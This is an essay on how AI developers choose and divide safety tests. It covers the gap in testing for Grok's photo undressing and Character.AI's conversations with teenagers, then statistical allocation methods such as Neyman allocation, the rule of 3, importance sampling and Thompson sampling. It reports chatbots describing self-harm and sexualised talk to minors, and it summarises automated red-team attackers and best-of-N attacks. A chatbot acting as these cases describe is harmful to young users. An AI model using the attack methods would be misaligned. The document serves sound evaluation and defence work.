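Published tests poorly covered the use of models to edit photographs into non-consensual nude images. The leading public test sets consisted of text prompts, and the three that Zeng and colleagues compared in 2024 had no prompts on non-consensual nudity. xAI's August 2025 safety report on Grok 4 appears to cover written answers and agent tasks but not edited photographs. Such tests were possible, since OpenAI had reported results for its image generator in March 2025.

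The law explains only part of the gap in testing. A tester who asked Grok to undress a child in a photograph could have committed a crime, but xAI could have legally tested many of the requests with photographs of adult volunteers. A few dozen attempts to edit the volunteers into bikinis would probably have revealed the problem.

X's immediate response was to restrict the feature on 14 January 2026, but Engadget reported that the separate Grok app still undressed people in real photographs. The incident had less visible effect on what other companies published. Six months later, OpenAI's image tests for GPT-5.6 still checked only how the model responded when users supplied pictures along with disallowed requests.

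### Character.AI and its young users

Many teenagers used Character.AI, which let users talk to invented characters. In October 2024, a Florida mother sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots. Two Texas families sued that December. Their complaint alleged that a chatbot had described self-harm to a 17-year-old and suggested that killing parents who limit screen time was understandable. It also alleged that a girl had encountered sexualised conversations from the age of nine.

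Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle these and other cases in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the allegations were true. The alleged harm came from long relationships in which a chatbot discussed violence with a child. A test that looks for graphic injuries in single replies would have missed nearly all of it.

Published tests at the time offered little help. The first version of the MLCommons benchmark, from April 2024, simulated only adults. Character.AI does not appear to have published scores by harm category. *MinorBench* and *Safe-Child-LLM* both followed in 2025, but most of their tests are single prompts, which don't reproduce a months-long relationship.

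In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they measure and test for harm to children. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters, rather than relying on better tests.

### Do incidents lead to new tests?

It is plausible that developers add tests after something goes wrong in public. If so, new categories should appear soon after relevant incidents. OpenAI publishes enough safety reports to check this:

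| Change in OpenAI's published tests | Date | Relevant earlier event | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added mental health | October 2025 | Lawsuit over the death of a 16-year-old ChatGPT user, August 2025 | 2 months |
| Added violence | November 2025 | None obvious | – |
| Left out personal data | February 2026 | ChatGPT conversations in Google results, July 2025 | 7 months |
| Left sexual content about children out of one report | March 2026 | Grok images, January 2026 | 2 months |
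| Added under-18 evaluations | August 2026 | First Character.AI lawsuit above, October 2024 | 22 months |

Mental health fits the theory best, but OpenAI had announced work with doctors on how ChatGPT responds to distressed users a few weeks before the lawsuit, so the test was probably already under way. By December 2025, OpenAI was also reporting results for emotional reliance, a harm that features in several of the lawsuits.

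By contrast, OpenAI stopped publishing a personal-data score after a widely reported privacy failure, and it omitted sexual content about children from the GPT-5.3 Instant report soon after the Grok scandal. OpenAI's moderation researchers had included that category in their 2022 taxonomy, long before the scandal.

The under-18 evaluations may have been a response to two years of lawsuits and public pressure, or preparation for OpenAI's teen mode, which launched 12 days after they appeared. A company preparing a product for teenagers has reason to test it even if no one has sued.

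This comparison is small and favours the theory more than it should, because AI incidents are now so frequent that almost any new test will follow one that seems relevant. Starting with the incidents and checking which tests followed is more informative. Of the three above, only the Character.AI cases preceded a clear expansion in published tests of the harm involved. Incidents seem to influence coverage most when they lead to lawsuits and the developer can test for the harm legally and cheaply.

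Developers also add categories because of problems that the press never reports. OpenAI began tracking the calculator trick after finding it in GPT-5.1's real traffic. Williams and colleagues say their automated audit would have caught it before release, which suggests that developers don't always have to wait for a problem to appear in real use.

### Harms that nobody reports

Most incident databases depend on news coverage, and their entries are not a count of events, so they may not be a better basis for deciding what to test than a handful of famous cases. The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has at least two entries for the sexualised images generated by Grok, both entries dated 23 January 2026. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) describes 23,000 images as "likely depicting minors", while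 OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026) omits the word "likely". Both summaries are labelled as AI-generated.

The first entry also calls all three million images non-consensual. The center could tell from its sample whether an image was sexualised, but not whether the person in it had agreed. Anyone who used the database to compare harms would count one event twice and repeat this mistake about consent.

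Journalists could count the Grok images because Grok had posted them publicly. A leak of personal data usually happens in a private conversation. If a chatbot gives a stranger someone's phone number, the victim may notice only unwanted calls and have no way to connect them with a chatbot. The person who asked for the number has no reason to complain. Few of the user-flagged conversations in the *STAR* comparison concerned personal or financial data.

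Children are also unlikely to report what they see. A 13-year-old frightened by a horror story she asked for may not think of it as a fault in the product, and one who lied about her age to open the account has a reason to keep quiet. Parents may never see the conversation. The Character.AI cases became public after families discovered serious harm and hired lawyers, and few families would hire a lawyer over a gruesome story.

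## How to divide a fixed number of tests

A developer with time for 1,000 tests has to decide how many to spend on each harm. A test spent on sexual content can't also cover personal data, so coverage is an allocation problem. The usual starting point is an overall failure rate:

F = Σ w_c × p_c

Here p_c is the model's failure rate in category c, and w_c is the category's weight. The weights add up to 1.

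A developer can measure the failure rates, but the weights are a value judgement. If each weight is the category's share of real requests, F estimates how often users meet a failure, and a leaked home address counts the same as an overly explicit love scene. Multiplying each share by a severity score turns F into a measure of expected harm, but someone has to decide how much worse the leaked address is. Equal weights are a judgement too. A developer who adds up all the results sets weights without meaning to, because each category's share of the tests becomes its weight.

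### Five rules

In the next table, n is the total number of tests, K the number of categories, q_c a category's share of real requests, s_c its severity score and f_c the previous model's failure rate.

| Rule | Tests for category c | Best case | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal counts | n / K | The developer knows little about the harms | Splitting a category in two nearly doubles its tests |
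| Prevalence | n × q_c | The developer wants to know what ordinary users experience | Rare but serious harms get very few tests |
| Severity | n × s_c / Σ s | One failure would do great damage | People disagree about the scores, and the rule ignores how often failures happen |
| Past failures | n × f_c / Σ f | The developer wants to find and fix weaknesses | A category with a perfect score gets no tests |
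| Uncertainty (Neyman allocation) | n × w_c σ_c / Σ w σ | The developer wants the most precise estimate of F | Categories with little weight get poor estimates of their own |

SORRY-Bench follows the first rule. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks are closer to the fourth, since the company builds them around cases that its models handled badly. Safety engineers in other fields combine several rules. For tests of self-driving cars, *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) multiplies severity by how often a situation arises, how hard it is to detect and how likely good average results are to make people overconfident.

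The fifth rule takes its name from the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. It depends on σ_c, the standard deviation of the results within a category. For tests that a model either passes or fails,

σ_c = √(p_c × (1 − p_c))

Test results vary most when the model fails half the time, and hardly vary when it nearly always passes or nearly always fails. In those last two cases, a few tests are enough to estimate the failure rate.

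The formula follows from the variance of the estimated F, which is Σ w_c²σ_c² / n_c if the tests are independent. Adding one test to a category with n_c tests reduces this variance by w_c²σ_c² / (n_c(n_c + 1)). *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) shows that giving each new test to the category where it reduces the variance most produces the best possible division. The paper also gives a version for unequal costs, which divides each category's share by the square root of its cost per test. If a test of careless disclosure, with its invented inbox and documents, costs 25 times as much as a one-line prompt, it should get a fifth as many tests as it otherwise would.

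### A worked example

Suppose a developer is comparing its current model with a new one and knows the following. All the numbers are invented.

| Harm | Share of relevant requests | Severity of a failure | Current model's failure rate | New model's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 15% | 5 | 2% | 12% |
| Sexual content | 80% | 2 | 8% | 5% |
| Violent material shown to minors | 5% | 3 | 10% | 8% |

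To weight by expected harm, the developer multiplies each share by its severity and scales the results so that they add up to 1. This gives weights of 0.30, 0.64 and 0.06. The Neyman row below uses these weights and the current model's failure rates. The last two columns give the number of failures to expect in 1,000 tests.

| Rule | Personal data tests | Sexual content tests | Violent material tests | Current model's failures | New model's failures |
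|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal counts | 333 | 333 | 334 | 67 | 83 |
| Prevalence | 150 | 800 | 50 | 72 | 62 |
| Severity | 500 | 200 | 300 | 56 | 94 |
| Past failures | 100 | 400 | 500 | 84 | 72 |
| Neyman allocation | 180 | 743 | 77 | 71 | 65 |

The current model looks safer under two rules and the new model under three, although neither model has changed. The developer can avoid this by calculating a failure rate for each category and then applying the chosen weights. The overall rate is then 6.3 percent for the current model and 7.3 percent for the new one, however the tests are divided. Using the raw total from the Neyman row, the developer would have wrongly judged the new model safer.

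Once the developer has fixed the weights, the way the tests are divided affects only the precision of the estimate. For the current model, the standard error of F is 0.74 percentage points with Neyman allocation, 0.75 with allocation by prevalence, 0.98 with equal counts and 1.25 with allocation by severity. Equal counts would need about 1,770 tests to be as precise as Neyman allocation with 1,000.

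The more precise total comes with a less precise result for violent material. With 77 tests on violent material, a measured failure rate of 10 percent has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, compared with 3 points under equal counts. A developer that cares about what teenagers see might reasonably accept a less precise total. Even the total is not very reliable here, because if the developer wrote separate prompts for each model, it would rank the two models in the wrong order in about one run in five.

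### When the failure rates are unknown

Using Neyman allocation requires knowing the failure rates that the tests are supposed to measure. *Position* (2025) describes the usual solution for repeated queries to a language model, which is to run a small pilot on everything, estimate each σ from the results, and divide the remaining tests accordingly.

A small pilot can lead to a poor division of tests when failures are rare. A model that fails 2 percent of the time has an 82 percent chance of passing all ten tests in a pilot. The estimated σ is then zero, and the formula gives that category no more tests. Morikawa and colleagues simulated five categories with error rates from 2 to 35 percent. Dividing the tests after a small pilot produced a mean squared error 3.8 to 37.9 times as large as the ideal division did, while equal counts produced one only 1.4 to 1.5 times as large.

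A simple fix is to add half a failure and half a pass to each category's pilot results, as in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026). Ten clean results then count as a failure rate of about 4.5 percent, so the category can still receive tests. Morikawa and colleagues instead draw a plausible σ at random for each category before every test, so that categories with little data continue to be tested. In the same simulation, this method stayed within about 15 percent of the ideal. They still recommend a minimum number of tests per category, because optimizing only for a precise average can neglect a small group that matters for safety.

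Another option is to use a smaller model to estimate which areas are uncertain. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, grouped questions by how much a smaller model's answers varied, then gave more tests to the groups where the answers varied more. They needed 15 to 28 percent fewer expert labels than random sampling for the same precision. Their questions had checkable answers in subjects such as science, so the reduction could be quite different for safety tests.

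### The arithmetic of rare failures

If a model fails each independent test with probability p, it has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing all n. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after a clean result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Drug-safety specialists use the same "rule of 3" for side effects that no patient in a trial had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The next table applies the rule to different numbers of tests.

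| Tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 0.07% |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 9.8% | 98% |
| 333 | 0.9% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.1% |

OpenAI's personal-data test seems to have had 29 prompts, so even a perfect score could not rule out a failure rate of nearly 10 percent on prompts of that kind. This upper limit has to be higher when a developer makes the same claim about several categories at once, a problem that *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) addresses. If three categories each show no failures in n tests, a simple correction raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.1/n.

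Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that safety benchmarks still have value. A model that failed 1 percent of the time would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing all 299 tests in a set of that size, and many public test sets are larger. To rule out a failure rate of 0.1 percent with the same confidence, a developer would need about 3,000 tests, and for 0.01 percent about 30,000. Passing every test is therefore useful evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones.

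Measuring a rare failure takes far more tests than ruling out a common one. At the rate of 0.07 percent that OpenAI forecast for disallowed sexual content from GPT-5.6 Sol, a random sample would need about 143,000 turns to contain 100 cases on average:

100 / 0.0007 ≈ 143,000

A hundred cases would let a developer estimate the rate to within about a fifth of its value. The developer would need about 235,000 replies from each model to reliably tell a rate of 0.07 percent from one of 0.05 percent.

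A targeted test finds failures much faster. If a model fails on 30 percent of a set of difficult prompts, 333 of them will produce about 100 failures for engineers to study. But that 30 percent, like OpenAI's scores on difficult prompts, doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. A targeted test that finds no failures doesn't establish that rate either, because the model might fail mostly on a kind of request that the test set barely includes. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the test prompts could still resemble real attacks.

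A developer should use targeted tests to find failures and random samples to estimate how often they occur. *Importance sampling* combines the two by oversampling requests likely to cause failures and then correcting for the oversampling. If a type of request appears in the test ten times as often as in real traffic, each failure on it counts as a tenth of a failure.

The same idea works on a model's possible answers to a single prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports about the same estimates for most prompts from 1,000 samples chosen this way as from 10,000 ordinary samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) gets a similar benefit by using more of the budget on half-finished answers that look likely to end in a failure. These methods need a reasonable guess about where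 the failures are and can miss a kind of failure that the guess leaves out.

### Similar prompts and determined attackers

All of these calculations assume independent tests, but prompts written from the same template tend to produce the same result. Survey statisticians adjust for this with the *design effect*:

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With 1,000 prompts from 40 templates and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number of prompts is 294. If none of the prompts produces a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3 percent to about 1 percent, though Kaur warns that this shortcut is only approximate for such bounds. Writing more templates would help more than adding prompts to the existing ones.

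Adaptive attacks are an extreme case. Kaur counts 100 messages from an expert to a model as one trial if each message is based on the model's last reply. A second trial requires a different expert or random seed, with nothing carried over from the first.

Attackers also undermine the weighted sum, because it assumes that requests arrive in fixed proportions. Someone who wants any harmful output will look for the category where the model is weakest, so the largest p_c matters most. In the invented example, that is 10 percent for the current model and 12 percent for the new one. *RedTWIZ* (2025), which describes an automated attacker built for a competition, reports that spreading attempts evenly across categories had the lowest success rate of the strategies it compared.

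Most real attackers are less flexible. A stalker who wants a woman's address won't accept a violent story instead, but he will try another language, a roleplay or a false explanation, and he can repeat each attempt many times. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) reports that models that look robust to a single attempt can fail much more often under repeated ones. For personal data, it therefore makes sense to divide the tests by method of attack as well, and to report the result for the method the model resists least along with the average.

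### Tests that follow the failures

Instead of fixing the division in advance, a developer can adjust it as results come in. A common method is *Thompson sampling*. Before each test, a program draws a plausible failure rate for every category from

θ_c ~ Beta(failures + 1, passes + 1)

and tests the category with the highest draw. A category with many failures usually wins. One with few tests has a wide range of plausible rates, so it still wins sometimes.

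Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) added severity to this method in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*. They used 824 recorded trials of an AI airline agent on 70 scenarios and scored each scenario from 1, for looking something up, to 5, for an action the agent could not undo. Their program multiplied each draw by this score. It also used features of each scenario, such as whether a payment was involved, to predict failures before any trial.

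With 50 trials, the adaptive program found 86 percent of the severity-weighted failures that could have been found with perfect foresight. Giving every scenario the same number of trials found 25 percent, because a third of those trials went to scenarios that never failed. A much simpler rule, which mostly picked the scenario with the highest product of severity and observed failure rate, reached 82 percent, so most of the gain did not depend on the more elaborate statistics. The adaptive program's advantage shrank as the number of trials grew, and with 700 trials it found nearly all the failures, compared with 81 percent for equal counts.

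These results come from replaying old trials of one agent in one setting. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury also warn that a scenario with few trials is unexamined rather than safe, and that a wrong severity score would steer tests away from failures that matter.

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2026) used Thompson sampling to choose among 12 risk categories while a language model wrote new attacks. On all three collections of test cases, this found more failures than sending the original prompts unchanged, for every model that had a comparison. Part of that gain came from the new attacks, so the experiment doesn't show how much the choice of category contributed.

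Failure rates from such a search are a poor basis for comparing models. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the target fixed and tried each of seven models as attack writer and as judge, in every combination. Averaged over the judges, the failure rate ranged from 13 to 58 percent depending on which model wrote the attacks. The researchers say their rates are not estimates of how often failures occur in real use. None of their 12 default categories has personal data, sexual content or gore in its name. An adaptive program can move tests only between the categories on its list, so it would not show that gore needs its own category.

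### After a perfect score

Rules that assign tests according to past failures can miss new failures in saturated categories, where a model already passes every test. Suppose a model passes every personal-data test, so the developer moves those tests to other categories. The next model then has no recorded personal-data failures because it was never tested for them, which seems to confirm the decision. But later training may have changed the behaviour. For example, training a model to be more helpful with everyday requests could also make it more willing to look up a stranger's address.

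Direct evidence of this is scarce, partly because a developer that drops a test no longer has the score that would reveal the problem. In the nearest example, OpenAI kept its extremism test after several perfect results, and the score then fell with GPT-5.5.

Keeping a small test uses few of the available prompts. A developer needs about 3/r independent prompts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure if the failure rate returns to r. That means 29 prompts for a rate of 10 percent and 59 for a rate of 5 percent, and 59 is about 6 percent of a total of 1,000. Zhang and colleagues suggest turning the failures found by an adaptive search into regression cases, which a developer reruns whenever the model changes. Some of the prompts should be new each time, because a model can learn to handle the old ones without becoming safer in general.

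### Can severity go on one scale?

A serious objection to this weighting is that the harms are too different to compare. A leaked address, a sexual depiction of a child and a nightmare caused by a horror story can't be measured in the same unit, so a severity score of 5 or 2 may only make a guess look precise.

Existing scales give the objection some support. *MME-Safety* (2026) scores harm from 0 to 10, where 1 to 3 means minor, reversible harm, 4 to 6 means irreversible harm that doesn't kill, and 7 to 10 means lethal or catastrophic harm. A sexual image of a real child would probably score no more than 6 unless the scorer called it catastrophic. A leaked address could fall almost anywhere on the scale, depending on who receives it. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) partly addresses this by scoring the likelihood of harm to a particular user separately from its severity. This would suit gore, where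 the harm depends on the reader's age.

*A Comparative Analysis of Ethical and Safety Gaps in LLMs* (2025) gives partly unsafe answers a weight of 2.7 and directly unsafe ones 5.0, and justifies these weights by arguing that any weights in the right order allow a meaningful comparison. But the right order isn't enough to rank models, because the ranking can also depend on the size of the weights. Suppose one model gives five directly unsafe answers and another gives ten partly unsafe ones. The first model scores 25 and the second 27, so the first looks safer. If the smaller weight were 2.0, the weights would still be in the right order, but the second model would score 20 and look safer.

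One alternative is to rank by the worst failures first. *SkillDRE* (2026) sets its weights so far apart that no reduction in minor findings can make up for an additional grave one. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) uses the highest severity in any category instead of adding the categories up. With either approach, developers don't have to decide how many gory stories are as bad as one leaked address. But a strict ranking would also rate a model with a thousand moderate failures as better than one with a single grave failure, and if developers used it to divide tests, nearly all of them would go to the gravest harm.

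The objection that no severity score is a measurement is correct, but a developer still has to choose, because any division of 1,000 tests gives some harms more attention than others. The developer can check whether disagreement about a score would change its decision. In the worked example, the current model is better if a personal-data failure has a severity above 3.4, and otherwise the new model is better. Two people who score that failure 4 and 9 would therefore both choose the current model. Outsiders can do this check only if the developer publishes its scores. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) asked one company that ranks risks by likelihood and severity to do so.

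Sexual content about children probably shouldn't be on the severity scale. The example's severity of 2 for sexual content averages this material with adult fiction, which hides the category's most serious failures. Since OpenAI prohibits sexual content about children for every user, it has no reason to accept more failures there in exchange for better results elsewhere. A developer with such a ban can first set aside enough tests to check that the failure rate stays below an acceptable maximum, then use weights to divide the rest.
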